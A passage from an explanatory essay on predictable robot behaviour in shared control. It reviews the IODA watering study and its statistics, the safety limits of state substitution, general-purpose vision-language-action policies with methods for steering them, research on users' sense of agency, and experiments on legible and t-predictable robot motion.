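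The watering study tested IODA with human participants. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup of beads past five containers, each on its own scale, while the participant controlled only the roll of its wrist. Participants were told to fill the containers as evenly as possible and to use as many beads as they could. Each trial ended after 60 seconds or when the arm reached the end of its path.

All 18 participants used three systems in counterbalanced order: the unaltered policy, the version that always stopped while beads were spilling, and IODA.

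Sheidlower and colleagues had trained IODA's detector on successful rollouts of the policy, but each participant watched only three deliveries. The detector therefore measured how far the arm was from its normal behaviour, as a proxy for how far it was from what a particular participant remembered.

The main measure of performance was *pour error*. A perfect pour would put 68 g of beads in each container. If $b_i$ is the weight in container $i$, the error is the total shortfall:

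$$\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \max(68 - b_i,\, 0)$$

Suppose a participant pours 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 g. The first two containers have no shortfall, and the others fall short by 8, 18 and 28 g, so the pour error is 54 g. The formula leaves out the 14 g of excess in the first two because those beads are already counted as shortfall in the other containers. The remaining 40 g of shortfall are beads that missed the containers or stayed in the cup. Emptying the whole cup into one container would give an error of 272 g, and never tipping it would give 340 g.

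IODA performed best on every measure. Participants said it matched their expectations most closely and surprised them least, and they made the smallest pour errors with it. The differences from the unaltered policy in expectation ratings and pour error were very large, with p-values that rounded to zero and Bayes factors above 10,000. (A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if two versions differ than if they do not.) Under the unaltered policy, the arm often moved away from the participant once the wrist turned, so beads missed the containers.

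IODA's advantage over the stopping version was smaller. IODA matched expectations somewhat better ($p = 0.0064$, Bayes factor 7.05) and led to slightly smaller pour errors ($p = 0.020$, Bayes factor 2.97). It was also significantly quicker, as expected, since it does not stop the arm. Stopping matched expectations better than the unaltered policy did ($p = 0.0099$, Bayes factor 5.04).

However, five participants eventually learned to exploit the unaltered arm's unexpected return across the bed. Tufts University's *Advancing values-driven AI and human-robot interaction* describes another experiment from the same laboratory, in which an arm tried to help people towards the wrong goal. Most of them noticed and found ways to get what they wanted anyway. People can evidently work around a robot's odd behaviour if it is regular enough and they have time, so IODA's advantage should be greatest on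 a first attempt.

### Did meeting expectations improve the pours?

Expectation ratings correlated with pour error, and Sheidlower and colleagues conclude from this that meeting expectations is critical to performance under partitioned control. The correlation cannot establish that, partly because the outcome of a pour may have influenced the rating that followed it.

The differences between the versions could also have produced the correlation, which the researchers report for partitioned control as a whole, not separately for each version. If everyone rated IODA much higher than the unaltered policy and poured much better with it, ratings and errors would correlate strongly, even if, among people using the same version, those who were less surprised poured no better than the rest.

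The same people used every version in a balanced order, so the experiment shows that switching to IODA improved the pours. But a steadily moving cup is easier to pour evenly from than one that stops or swerves, whatever the user expected. The familiar movement was also the most useful one in this task, so the study cannot separate the effects of familiarity and usefulness.

A further experiment could test whether expectations matter or only steady movement does. Half the participants would first watch deliveries in which the arm spills a little and stops each time, and the other half would watch clean deliveries. Everyone would then pour with the same stopping version. If expectations matter, the first group should make smaller errors. Otherwise, the groups should do equally well.

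The study also did not compare IODA with a recording of one delivery replayed at the usual speed. The researchers expected IODA to keep the arm roughly on its original path whatever the user did with the wrist, and a recording would do that too. IODA should do better when the robot has to adapt, for instance if someone nudges the arm or the cup has to go somewhere new, but the watering task did not require this.

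The statistical tests are also flawed. Each participant used all three versions, so the measurements are matched, but the paper reports tests for independent samples, which treat them as if they came from different people. Suppose that pour errors have a standard deviation of 40 g with each version and that the averages for two versions differ by 30 g. With 18 people, the independent test gives a $t$ statistic of 2.25. If people who pour well with one version also tend to pour well with the other, with a correlation of 0.5, the correct paired test gives 3.18, but with a correlation of −0.5 it gives 1.84.

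Someone who pours well with one version probably pours well with the others, so the published tests may well understate the evidence. No plausible correction would erase the gap between IODA and the unaltered policy. IODA's small advantage over stopping is less certain. The result for pour error narrowly misses the p-value threshold of 0.017 that a Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple comparisons, would set for the three pairwise comparisons.

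The study was also narrow, with one task, one controlled dimension and one attempt with each version. The researchers defend the single attempt by arguing that people often need a new task to work the first time. But the order was balanced, so only six people used each version first. The other 12 had already poured with a different version, which may have changed what they expected. Participants had also known the arm for only a few minutes, whereas Sally has lived with hers for months. Thirteen of the 18 were aged 18 to 24.

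In their 2023 paper, the researchers planned two studies with people. In the first, users would predict the robot's behaviour from what they had seen, to test IODA's underlying assumption. The second would cover more complicated tasks, such as watering plants and organising a kitchen, and the watering study carried out part of it. Sheidlower's list of publications includes no later paper devoted to IODA, though a doctoral thesis, *Empowering Approaches for Creative, Intentional, and Informed Use of Robots* (2025), continues the wider theme. The evidence that IODA helps people therefore still comes from those 18 participants.

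### What the policy can no longer respond to

The most serious objection to IODA concerns safety. When the state is unusual, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest familiar one, so the policy has no information about what is unusual. This does no harm when the only unusual thing is Sally's wrist, because she tilted it on purpose. But suppose the arm's state includes the positions of people nearby, and a child reaches across the flower bed while she is pouring. None of the stored deliveries has a child in the way, so the replacement state has a clear path, and the policy would keep the arm moving.

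Some policies already behave like this without IODA. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a popular kind of policy that learns from demonstrations and produces each movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. They trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup. When they then gave it images of a cat and a dog, it reproduced one of its training movements almost exactly. Given unfamiliar images, it tended to repeat one or two such movements.

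Someone who had watched the demonstrations would recognise the movement, even though it would have nothing to do with what was in front of the robot. He and colleagues do not claim that the movement was the right one. They also built a simpler policy that explicitly looks up the closest stored image and raises a flag when even that image is too different from the current one. The flag could prompt the robot to stop or ask for help, whereas IODA would carry on.

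Methods that edit a robot's camera images carry a similar risk, even when they improve performance. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for general-purpose policies that turn images and a verbal instruction into actions. The method paints irrelevant objects out of the image before the policy receives it. In a simulated task of putting a spoon on a towel among 18 similar-looking objects, it raised the success rate from 43.0% to 77.5%. In a task of putting a carrot on a plate, the policy did worse with the method than without it, perhaps because the surrounding objects had provided useful cues.

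The method creates the cleaned-up background once, at the start of each run, and reuses it for every later image. It restores the robot's arm to the picture but not a person's hand, which could disappear if it reached into a painted-over area. An earlier method, from *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024), also identifies irrelevant objects at the start, assuming that the scene will not change.

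*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) points out that a distraction in one context may become critical to safety in another. A phone beside the flowers makes no difference to an arm carrying an upright cup, but it matters once Sally starts to pour.

### Stopping or steering back

A robot that meets an unfamiliar state could instead stop, or try to return to familiar ground. Di Palo and Johns (2020), in *SAFARI*, combine these responses. Their system uses a learned model of how the world changes to plan actions that lead to more familiar states, and adds the first of these to the policy's own action:

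$$a_t = \pi(s_t) + \beta\, a_{\text{plan}}$$

The weight $\beta$ is set to 0.2. If the system's uncertainty still exceeds a threshold, the robot stops. Steering back raised the average number of successes out of 50 simulated trials from 7.6 to 8.8 when the robot moved one cube and from 3.4 to 5.9 when it stacked two. *Latent Policy Barrier* (2025) has the same aim. It predicts where the robot's actions will lead and adjusts them to stay close to the expert's demonstrations.

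These systems treat an unfamiliar state as a mistake to correct, but Sally created this one on purpose by tilting the cup to pour. Her arm cannot turn the cup upright because she controls the wrist. It could only change the path she is relying on, or stop until she finishes pouring.

Stopping keeps a drink-delivery robot from spreading a spill, but in the watering study it surprised people more than IODA did. It can also be dangerous, because an arm that stops moving while pouring hot coffee onto someone's hand will keep pouring it there.

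Whether the robot should carry on depends on how likely it is that the unusual feature matters. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $c$, carrying on when something really is wrong costs $H$, and stopping would prevent that harm. If $p$ is the probability that something is wrong, carrying on is the better choice only when

$$pH < (1-p)\,c$$

If the harm is 99 times as bad as a spoiled pour, $p$ must be below 1%. But a detector of unfamiliar states does not estimate $p$. A tilted wrist and a child's arm may be equally far from the stored deliveries and so get the same score, even though they could require opposite responses.

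A designer could avoid relying on that one score by giving the policy and a separate safety system different inputs. The policy would receive a state in which only the wrist angle was imaginary, while the safety system would use the real sensor readings and could override the policy. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) uses this kind of division for robots that share a space with people. A separate avoidance method moves the arm away from a person. This can leave the policy in an unfamiliar state, and a version of the latent policy barrier then guides it back to familiar ones.

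With such a system, Sally's arm would keep a steady pace while she poured and still swerve to avoid the child. The swerve would surprise her and might ruin the watering, but she would presumably want the arm to swerve anyway. However, the safety system would only protect against dangers its designers had thought to include, and they might not have thought of a phone among the flowers.

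## Does the case hold for robots run by general-purpose models?

IODA needs a policy that does one task and a set of rollouts the user has watched. Newer research robots often run on a *vision-language-action model*, a general-purpose policy that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into actions. If Sally's arm ran on one, she could ask it to carry a cup and then fold a towel, even if she had never seen it fold anything. The most similar case she had seen might then be a poor guide to what the arm would do. But these policies also fail often, so people have a reason to stay at the controls, and someone who can correct every part of a robot's movement may have less need to predict it.

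### From an instruction to a movement

Developers make such a policy by taking a network already trained on images and text and training it further on recordings of robots at work. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by the company Physical Intelligence. The policy outputs an *action chunk*, a series of 50 future commands, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a new chunk. At 50 commands per second, a chunk covers one second, and a new one takes over every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Even someone who could read the current chunk would know the robot's commands for certain only for the next fraction of a second.

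Like the diffusion policy that He and colleagues studied, the model turns random noise into commands. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* that the noise often makes little difference. In a version of π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, changing the noise by one unit changed the commands by only about 0.001 units per dimension on average. In many of the failures they studied, almost every noise sample led to the same wrong reach, such as towards a cup instead of the plate named in the instruction. Newcomers would expect the robot to follow the instruction, but after a few attempts they could learn to expect it to reach for the cup.

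Such habits come from the training data. Ai and colleagues explain that if the recorded robots always did the same thing in a certain scene, a model will often copy them and ignore the instruction. They tested this by asking robots to clear up the wrong way round, putting rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin. Earlier models struggled, but π0.7 did much better.

A model can also use a different technique from the one people have seen. Human operators folding shirts with a small two-armed robot often tilted the gripper to hold the fabric against the table. On a larger robot with no laundry data, the model π0.7 gripped the shirt from straight above, which suited that robot's arms better. Someone familiar with the small robot would have expected the larger one to tilt its gripper too.

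### Moved objects and reworded instructions

LIBERO-PRO is a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tabletop tasks. According to Gökmen and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 96.4% of runs with reworded instructions but in only 26.6% when objects had swapped places. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same weakness in a single task, putting cream cheese in a basket. π0.5 succeeded 22.9% of the time when the cheese was 15 cm or more from its original position. A person would see this as the same task, but the displaced cheese is out of distribution for the robot's training data. Users have never seen that data, so they cannot easily tell which ordinary-looking scenes will make the robot fail.

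Wording can matter a great deal for world-action models, a related kind of policy that also predicts what the cameras will show next, even though the figure of 96.4% might suggest that it hardly matters. Abbas, Seraj and colleagues showed this in *Same Goal, Different Words* (October 2026), but left the same test of vision-language-action models to future work. They gave three world-action models 12 placement tasks in simulation, with eight starting positions and three wordings for each task, for a total of 864 rollouts. One wording told the robot to move a mustard bottle to the right of a raisin box. Another told it to move the bottle so that the box was to the left of the bottle. Both wordings describe the same arrangement, and the robot began from an identical scene for both.

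On average, runs reached a stable placement 12.2 percentage points more often when the wording gave the position of the object to be moved. For the mustard bottle, the robot succeeded in 20 of 24 runs with this wording and in 2 with the other. These results don't give a simple rule for phrasing, because the other wording worked better for putting a cube behind a bowl. In one run, the robot produced the requested arrangement by moving the bowl instead of the cube. Robots also undid their own work, so although 43.2% of runs reached a stable placement at some point, only 21.8% met the conditions at the end.

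If Sally's robot behaved like this, she could repeat a request in slightly different words, without thinking the difference mattered, and get a different movement. Remembering what the robot did last time would help only if she also remembered how she had worded the request.

### Three ways to share the controls

Zhou and colleagues leave these failures in the model and let a person steer past them. Their system, SAPS (Shared Autonomy for Policy Steering), takes the command that the model has already produced and combines it with the user's by the usual weighted average of action blending, with weight $\alpha$ for the policy and $1-\alpha$ for the user. Each command has six numbers, three for moving the hand and three for rotating it. The user controls the gripper separately, and the policy cannot immediately reverse what the user has done with it. While the user gives no command, $\alpha$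 is 1 and the policy has full control. Once the user steers, one of three rules sets the weight:

- *Takeover* sets $\alpha$ to 0, so the hand moves only as the user commands.
- *Equal blending* sets $\alpha$ to 0.5.
- *Weighting by agreement*, which the researchers call Cosine, calculates $\alpha$ from the angle $\theta$ between the two commands:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

If the commands point the same way, $\cos\theta$ is 1 and the policy's weight is $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or about 0.998. If they are perpendicular, the weight is 0.5. If they are opposite, it is $1/(1+e^{6})$, or about 0.002.

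Most of the shift in weight happens when the two commands are nearly perpendicular. At 60 degrees the policy still has 95% of the weight, and at 120 degrees it has 5%. If both commands are equally strong, a user who steers 30 degrees away from the policy's direction will therefore turn the arm's path by less than 0.2 degrees. To correct the path noticeably, they have to push sideways or backwards.

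The rules differ in how much the user must predict. Under takeover, the arm does what the user commands regardless of what the policy had planned, so the user doesn't need to predict the policy's behaviour until they let go. Under the other two rules, the effect of a command depends on where the policy is heading at that moment. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which the policy is steering left around an obstacle while the user wants to go right. A compromise between the two could hit the obstacle. Under weighting by agreement, the user can avoid this by pushing directly against the policy, but only if they can tell which way it is going.

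### Better results with a policy that often failed

Fourteen able-bodied people tried SAPS in simulation, where they put cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup with a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam. Everyone had three minutes to practise in each new environment. They then made three attempts at each task with plain teleoperation and with each of the three rules, without knowing which method was active.

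The table gives success rates, the average share of time under human control, and workload, scored from 0 to 100 on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

| | Policy alone | Teleoperation | Agreement | Equal blending | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation (14 people)** | | | | | |
| Success | 8.3% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Human control | 0% | 100% | 42.9% | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Workload | – | 49.0 | 31.1 | 53.1 | 32.2 |
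| **Real arm (13 people)** | | | | | |
| Success | 8.3% | 34.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Human control | 0% | 100% | 43.0% | 45.4% | 44.3% |
| Workload | – | 53.8 | 41.2 | 38.5 | 36.2 |

On the real arm, all three rules led to significantly more successes than teleoperation. In simulation, only weighting by agreement did, though takeover's advantage was close to significant ($p = 0.067$).

The policy and the user achieved more together than either did alone. On the real arm, choosing the better of the policy and teleoperation for each attempt would succeed at most 8.3 + 34.5 = 42.8% of the time, even if the two never succeeded on the same attempt. Takeover reached 77.4%, so the gain must have come from combining their efforts within an attempt, with the user getting the arm past a difficulty and the policy doing some of the rest.

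Equal blending did no better than teleoperation in simulation, and users found it slightly more work. Zhou and colleagues suggest a likely reason for the workload, which would also explain the success rate: one of the tasks required users to keep moving against the policy. If the policy moves left at full speed and the user steers right at full speed, equal blending gives

$$0.5\times(-1) + 0.5\times 1 = 0$$

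and the arm stands still. If the policy moves left at half speed, the arm goes right at only a quarter of full speed, and simulated attempts had a limit of 30 seconds. Weighting by agreement gives the user more than 99% of full speed in the same conflict, and takeover gives all of it.

Preferences mostly followed these results. In simulation, 7 of the 14 people ranked weighting by agreement first and 6 ranked takeover first. On the real arm, 6 of the 13 first-place rankings went to takeover, 4 to equal blending, 3 to weighting by agreement and none to teleoperation.

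Corrections help more when the policy does worse alone. On CALVIN, a simulated kitchen benchmark, π0.5 completed 91.3% of its subtasks without help. An expert's corrections on 13.7% of time steps raised this to 94.9%.

### Did users correct the policy or predict it?

Participants got good results with a policy that failed in more than nine attempts out of ten, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether they could predict what the arm would do next. The questions about workload and preference do not show this either, so the results may weaken the case for predictability less than they seem to.

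Users may have corrected the robot's mistakes instead of predicting them. They would have watched the arm, noticed when it headed for the wrong object, and steered it away. This requires quick reactions and a clear view, but no mental model of the policy. Takeover's success on the real arm fits this explanation, because users who had taken over could ignore the policy until they let go. The tasks also left room for correction, since an arm on its way to the wrong cup can turn back. But users could not recover from every mistake, because knocking an object over ended the attempt on the real arm.

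The other reading is that users succeeded because they learned the policy's habits. They had time to practise, and they attempted the same task 12 times, three with each of four methods. Nine of those attempts involved the policy. π0.5 tends to repeat the same wrong reach, which suggests there was something to learn. Users also had to predict what the policy would do when they released the stick. The policy had control for more than half the time, and users who let go too early would have seen it return to its mistake, so they had to judge, at least roughly, when the arm was in a position from which the policy could finish the job.

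Both readings could be partly right, since users might react to errors but anticipate when they can safely let go. An experiment could separate the two by having participants use two policies with the same success rate, one that always makes the same mistake and one that makes a different mistake each time. If correcting errors is enough, both policies should give similar results, but if people rely on knowing the robot's habits, the first should give better results after some practice. Asking participants just before they let go whether the robot will finish the task would measure their predictions directly.

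*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) did assess predictability, for a different system. Its robot arm infers the operator's goal from their gaze and the arm's motion, and adjusts how much of the work it does according to how uncertain that inference is. Participants reported high predictability, high perceived control and low workload, but these were ratings rather than forecasts of what the arm would do.

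Records of when users took over cannot resolve the question either. Pagliarani and colleagues would treat interventions as a sign that a movement is less predictable, but if the policy usually fails, a user may intervene because they foresaw the mistake.

Under either reading, the result does not apply to Sally's watering, because SAPS lets users correct all six dimensions of the hand's movement, while Sally controls only the wrist.

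### What a command does depends on the method

Other recent systems steer general-purpose policies in ways that affect what users have to anticipate. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the robot signal when it needs help. The policy, π0.5, does the reaching, and the system hands control to the user when both a detector finds from the wrist camera's image that contact is near and the policy is about to open or close the gripper. An on-screen message and joystick feedback tell the user about the handover.

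During these moments, Assistron avoids a problem with simple averaging. In an invented example, the policy is equally likely to pass 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right of a bottle, and the user steers 4 cm to the right. Equal blending moves the arm 7 cm to the right if the policy happened to choose right, but 3 cm to the left if it chose left. The same command could therefore produce opposite movements. Assistron instead treats the command $u$ as evidence about the movement $a$ that the user wants:

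$$p(a\mid u) \propto p(u\mid a)\,p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the policy would have made the movement without the user's command. If users' commands typically miss the intended movement by 5 cm (one standard deviation), a user who wants to pass on the right is about 25 times more likely to steer 4 cm to the right than one who wants to pass on the left. The arm then goes right about 96% of the time. The real system approximates this calculation so that it can respond quickly.

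Seventeen novices used Assistron to rearrange objects on a table. They completed 91.3% of the subtasks, compared with 96.3% using a joystick alone and 13.7% using only spoken instructions to the policy. Assistron required less mental and physical effort than the joystick, and people rated it quicker even though it took slightly longer (325 seconds against 306). But they rated it lower on trust and on doing what they wanted.

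The announcements may have contributed little to trust because they covered only some of the robot's mistakes. Once, after opening a drawer, the robot stayed at the drawer instead of fetching a grape, and the user had to notice this and guide the arm away.

Flow reversal steering passes the user's command through the model itself. In *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user chooses a direction, and the system turns it into a straight-line action chunk. The system then runs the model's noise-to-command process backwards to find the noise that would lead to that chunk, and runs the process forwards again from that noise. This would return the same straight line if the steps were infinitely small, but with ten steps it returns a similar movement that the model is more likely to make.

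As a result, the robot follows the user's direction only approximately. The steered movements tend to bend down towards objects when the gripper is empty and above a table, and upwards or towards containers when it is holding something. The downward bend helps a user who wants to pick up a bowl but hinders one who wants to pass over it. To predict the effect of a key press, the user has to know what the policy tends to do in that scene.

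Gökmen and colleagues propose a method that separates the user's choice of target from how the robot moves. The user can click on a target in the camera image, and the system nudges the model towards it at every step as the model turns noise into commands. Mathematically, this can only make some of the policy's existing movements more likely and others less likely. The robot may therefore go somewhere new while still moving in a way that a regular user would recognise. On a real arm, the method raised the score from 32% to 79%.

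*RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets the user draw a path on the camera image, and the drawing's influence fades over successive action chunks. For example, if the policy's share of control starts at 20% and rises by 20 percentage points per chunk, the drawing has no effect from the fifth chunk on. Depending on the policy, the robot moved in the direction the user had indicated after 97% to 100% of interventions. This is a good measure of whether the robot responds to a correction, but it does not show whether users could tell when the robot would go back to its own plan.

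π0.7 accepts guidance in its instructions, so a person can talk it through a new job one step at a time, such as loading an air fryer. Even so, Ai and colleagues give success rates of 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks, compared with often more than 90% for familiar ones.

The model can also work from *subgoal images*, generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Another model produces a new picture whenever the instruction changes or four seconds have passed. Ai and colleagues use the pictures to guide the robot, but a screen could also show them to the user as a forecast. In Brooks and Szafir's headset study, people benefited from also seeing the route, so a picture of the end point might not be enough.

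### Wanting to stay in control

One participant in the SAPS research ranked teleoperation without the policy first, both in simulation and on a real arm in his home, even though he was faster with the policy. He was a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who steered with large joysticks, using the movement he retained in his shoulders. In simulation, SAPS raised his success rate by 8.3% and cut his task times by 16.9% compared with teleoperation. On the real arm, it cut his times by 15.5% with no change in success.

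His workload scores only partly explain this. In simulation, he rated teleoperation at 39.2 and found both takeover (25.0) and weighting by agreement (28.3) easier. On the real arm, he rated teleoperation at 27.5 and all three SAPS rules as harder, at 36.7 to 44.2. Zhou and colleagues point to his unusual expertise with robot arms and his lack of training with SAPS. He also didn't know which rule was active, so he had to work out each time how the arm would respond to him, whereas he had years of experience with teleoperation. One person's ranking isn't enough to tell which of these factors mattered, but it shows that better results don't guarantee a preference for sharing control.

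*Sense of agency* is the feeling that one's own actions are producing what happens. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied it with 24 people and the same blending formula. As the robot's weight in the formula rose from 0 to 1, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less in control of it. Across attempts, the correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52.

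According to the comparator model, a common explanation in psychology, people compare the outcome they expected from an action with the one they observe, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. Collier and colleagues suppose that users expect the arm to move exactly as they command, so they propose the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement as a rough measure of lost agency. Their robot headed straight for a known object, which should be easy to predict, yet people still felt less in control as the robot's share of control grew. Even a predictable robot can evidently reduce the user's sense of agency.

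By that measure, partitioned control has an advantage over blending. Sally's wrist turns exactly as she commands, so the angle is zero in the dimension she controls. She may feel fully responsible for the pouring but still be surprised by the cup's path.

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, compared wider differences in autonomy. They described four household robots to 21 people, who rated how much agency they would feel with each on a scale of 1 to 5. The ratings estimated by their statistical model were 3.4 for a robot that the user steers, 2.5 for one that works alone after the user has taught it, and 1.5 for one that works alone as its manufacturer programmed it. The estimate for a robot steered remotely by a stranger was about 1.4, even though that robot is not autonomous. People's sense of agency seems to depend more on who decides how the robot behaves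 than on whether it acts by itself.

Preferences also depended on the risk. For watering plants and fetching the post, people mostly chose one of the two robots that work alone. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves. Participants responded to descriptions and a general video, and none of the four robots shared control with its user. One of the six questions was about how predictable the outcomes would be, so the agency score partly measures predictability and cannot show how the two are related.

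People can also feel in control without giving any commands. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, analysed comments from people who had tried two feeding robots. One used sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing and talking, and waited until the person was ready for the next bite. The other adjusted its speed and distance when the person's face showed signs of discomfort. Of the relevant comments, 11 of 15 about the first robot and 13 of 15 about the second described feeling in control because the robot responded to what the person was doing. That feeling depended on the robot reading the person correctly. One participant noted that the first robot sometimes missed that they were still chewing, and Gupta and colleagues found that such mismatches made people watch the robot more closely.

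## Does predictable behaviour help people and robots who work side by side?

Sally steers part of her robot, but many people who work with robots don't steer them at all. They have their own job and fit it around what the robot does next. This arrangement has been studied for longer, and in more experiments, than partitioned control. In several of these experiments, the most helpful robot was the one whose movement showed people something they didn't yet know, such as which object it was going for or which job it would do next, rather than the one that moved as they would expect.

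### Making tea with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in a mock coffee shop. For each tea order, a two-armed robot fetched a coloured cup while a participant collected the ingredients from bins of the same colour. Nobody told the participant which cup was next, so they had to work it out from the arm's movement.

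Each round had four orders. The robot took the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so participants had to guess only on the first and third orders, because one cup was left in the row on the second and fourth. The first order was easy to guess because the front cups stood far apart. The third was a harder test because the back cups were closer together and further from the robot.

The robot reached for the cups in one of three ways. In *functional* motion, the arm only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. A common kind of planner built the path from random samples, so the arm twisted and turned. *Predictable* motion took the efficient path, and *legible* motion swung out early to distinguish the target cup from the one next to it. The researchers gave all three motions the same duration, so a longer path did not delay the robot. Eighteen people each worked with all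 three.

On the third order, people identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion ($p = 0.01$), and 17 of the 18 participants were quicker. Functional motion was much slower than either. On the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

People lost much of their head start before the order was complete. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference in total time was not significant ($p = 0.27$). Some of those who guessed early hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 still preferred the legible motion.

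The results for functional motion probably exaggerate the harm an ordinary planner would do, because the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible one. Even so, few participants seemed to feel unsafe. They mainly complained that they couldn't coordinate with the robot, and one called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up.

Participants in the coffee shop study tended to rate the legible reach as more predictable than the efficient one, and their ratings of legibility and predictability had a correlation of 0.91. The researchers then asked 16 other people to imagine the reach they would expect and watch videos of both. These people didn't have to guess which cup the robot was reaching for, and they chose the efficient reach about 70% of the time. The coffee shop participants had apparently decided afterwards that they had expected the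 motion that helped them. Participants in the watering study may have done the same.

### When the efficient reach is better

Legible motion helps an observer infer the robot's goal, so it offers little to someone who already knows the goal. In that case, exaggerating the motion only takes the robot off the path the observer expects.

The observer may also be able to tell the goal from an efficient path. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) explain in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that the two kinds of motion coincide when an efficient path to the goal would make no sense for any other goal. The first tea order nearly met this condition.

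Dragan and colleagues suggest that predictable motion is best when people work close enough to the robot for a surprising movement to bother them, and either don't need to infer its goal or can do so easily. Their experiment only partly supports this. Predictable motion tied with legible motion on the easy order and did not beat it on any measure of performance.

Exaggerated movements slow the task when the robot cannot make up the lost time by moving faster. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, measured this delay in a task where people did steer. Fifteen participants used a game controller to guide an arm to one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, while the robot inferred which box they wanted and helped. In one version, the arm favoured movements that made sense for the inferred box but not for the other. People applied 27% less control effort with this version, presumably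 because they could see that the robot had identified the box they wanted. But the average reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

An earlier simulation with 20 people supports that explanation. Halfway through each attempt, the simulation paused and participants said which of two goals they thought the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance, 96% with moderately legible assistance, and 99% with the most legible setting. Some found the most legible setting too assertive and rated it lower for collaboration. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A clear movement might expose the mistake sooner, but the robot would also be harder to overrule because it takes more control as its confidence rises.

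Whether exaggeration saves time overall depends on how often people would otherwise be unsure of the robot's goal. If it adds 1.2 seconds to every reach and saves the person 3 seconds of waiting whenever the goal would have been unclear, it saves time overall only if more than $1.2/3$, or 40%, of reaches are unclear. In the tea task, one order in four was ambiguous, so with these timings a robot that exaggerated every reach would add more time than it saved.

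### Choosing a first move that gives away the rest

People may know a robot's goal and still not know how it will get there. Someone cooking with a robot may know that it is going to chop all the vegetables, but not in which order. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, address this with *t-predictability*, the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first $t$ actions can correctly infer all the others. For a plan with actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, starting state $S$ and goal $G$, it is

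$$\mathcal{P}_t = P(a_{t+1},\ldots,a_T \mid S, G, a_1,\ldots,a_t)$$

When $t = 0$, the observer has seen nothing and must guess the whole plan, which is predictability in the 2013 sense. For larger $t$, the robot can use its opening moves to help the observer predict the rest. Unlike a legible robot, which signals a goal fixed in advance, it also chooses the ending, and looks for one that is easy to predict from those moves.

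As in the 2013 model, the calculation assumes that people expect efficiency. A plan with cost $c$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta c}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly they expect it. If the costs of separate actions add up, the cost of the opening moves cancels out, and

$$\mathcal{P}_t = \frac{e^{-\beta\, c(\text{rest of the plan})}}{\sum_{\text{possible endings}} e^{-\beta\, c(\text{ending})}}$$

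In the paper's main example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route goes to target 5 first. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of 1, 2 and 3 remains unclear. If the robot starts with target 1 instead, people can be fairly sure that 2, 3, 4 and 5 will follow.

A made-up layout with the same pattern shows where the difference comes from. Targets 1 to 4 are at the corners of a square, in order, with sides of 2.83 metres. Target 5 is 4 metres beyond corner 4, on the line from the square's centre through that corner. The robot starts 3.6 metres from target 5 and 4.1 metres from target 1, and $\beta$ is 1 per metre.

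| First target | Total route | Most likely ending | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.1 m | 4-3-2-1 or 4-1-2-3 (tied) | 29% each |
| 1 | 16.6 m | 2-3-4-5 | 76% |

After visiting target 5, the robot can go round the square in either direction and travel the same distance, so an observer cannot tell which way it will go. After visiting target 1, it has only one short route left. Half a metre of extra travel raises the chance of a correct forecast from 29% to 76%.

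The number of possible endings to a route after the first move grows from 24 with five targets to 362,880 with ten. Fisac and colleagues therefore add up only the shortest endings, since longer ones contribute very little to the sum. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut gave the same 1-predictable route as the full calculation 242 times. In the other 28, its route was still 99% as predictable on average.

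### Testing whether people can guess the rest

In an online experiment, 200 people predicted the routes of three robots. One robot took the shortest route. The other two planned their routes for an observer who had already seen them visit one target (the 1-predictable robot) or two (the 2-predictable robot). Each participant saw none, one or two visits, the same number every time, and then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them.

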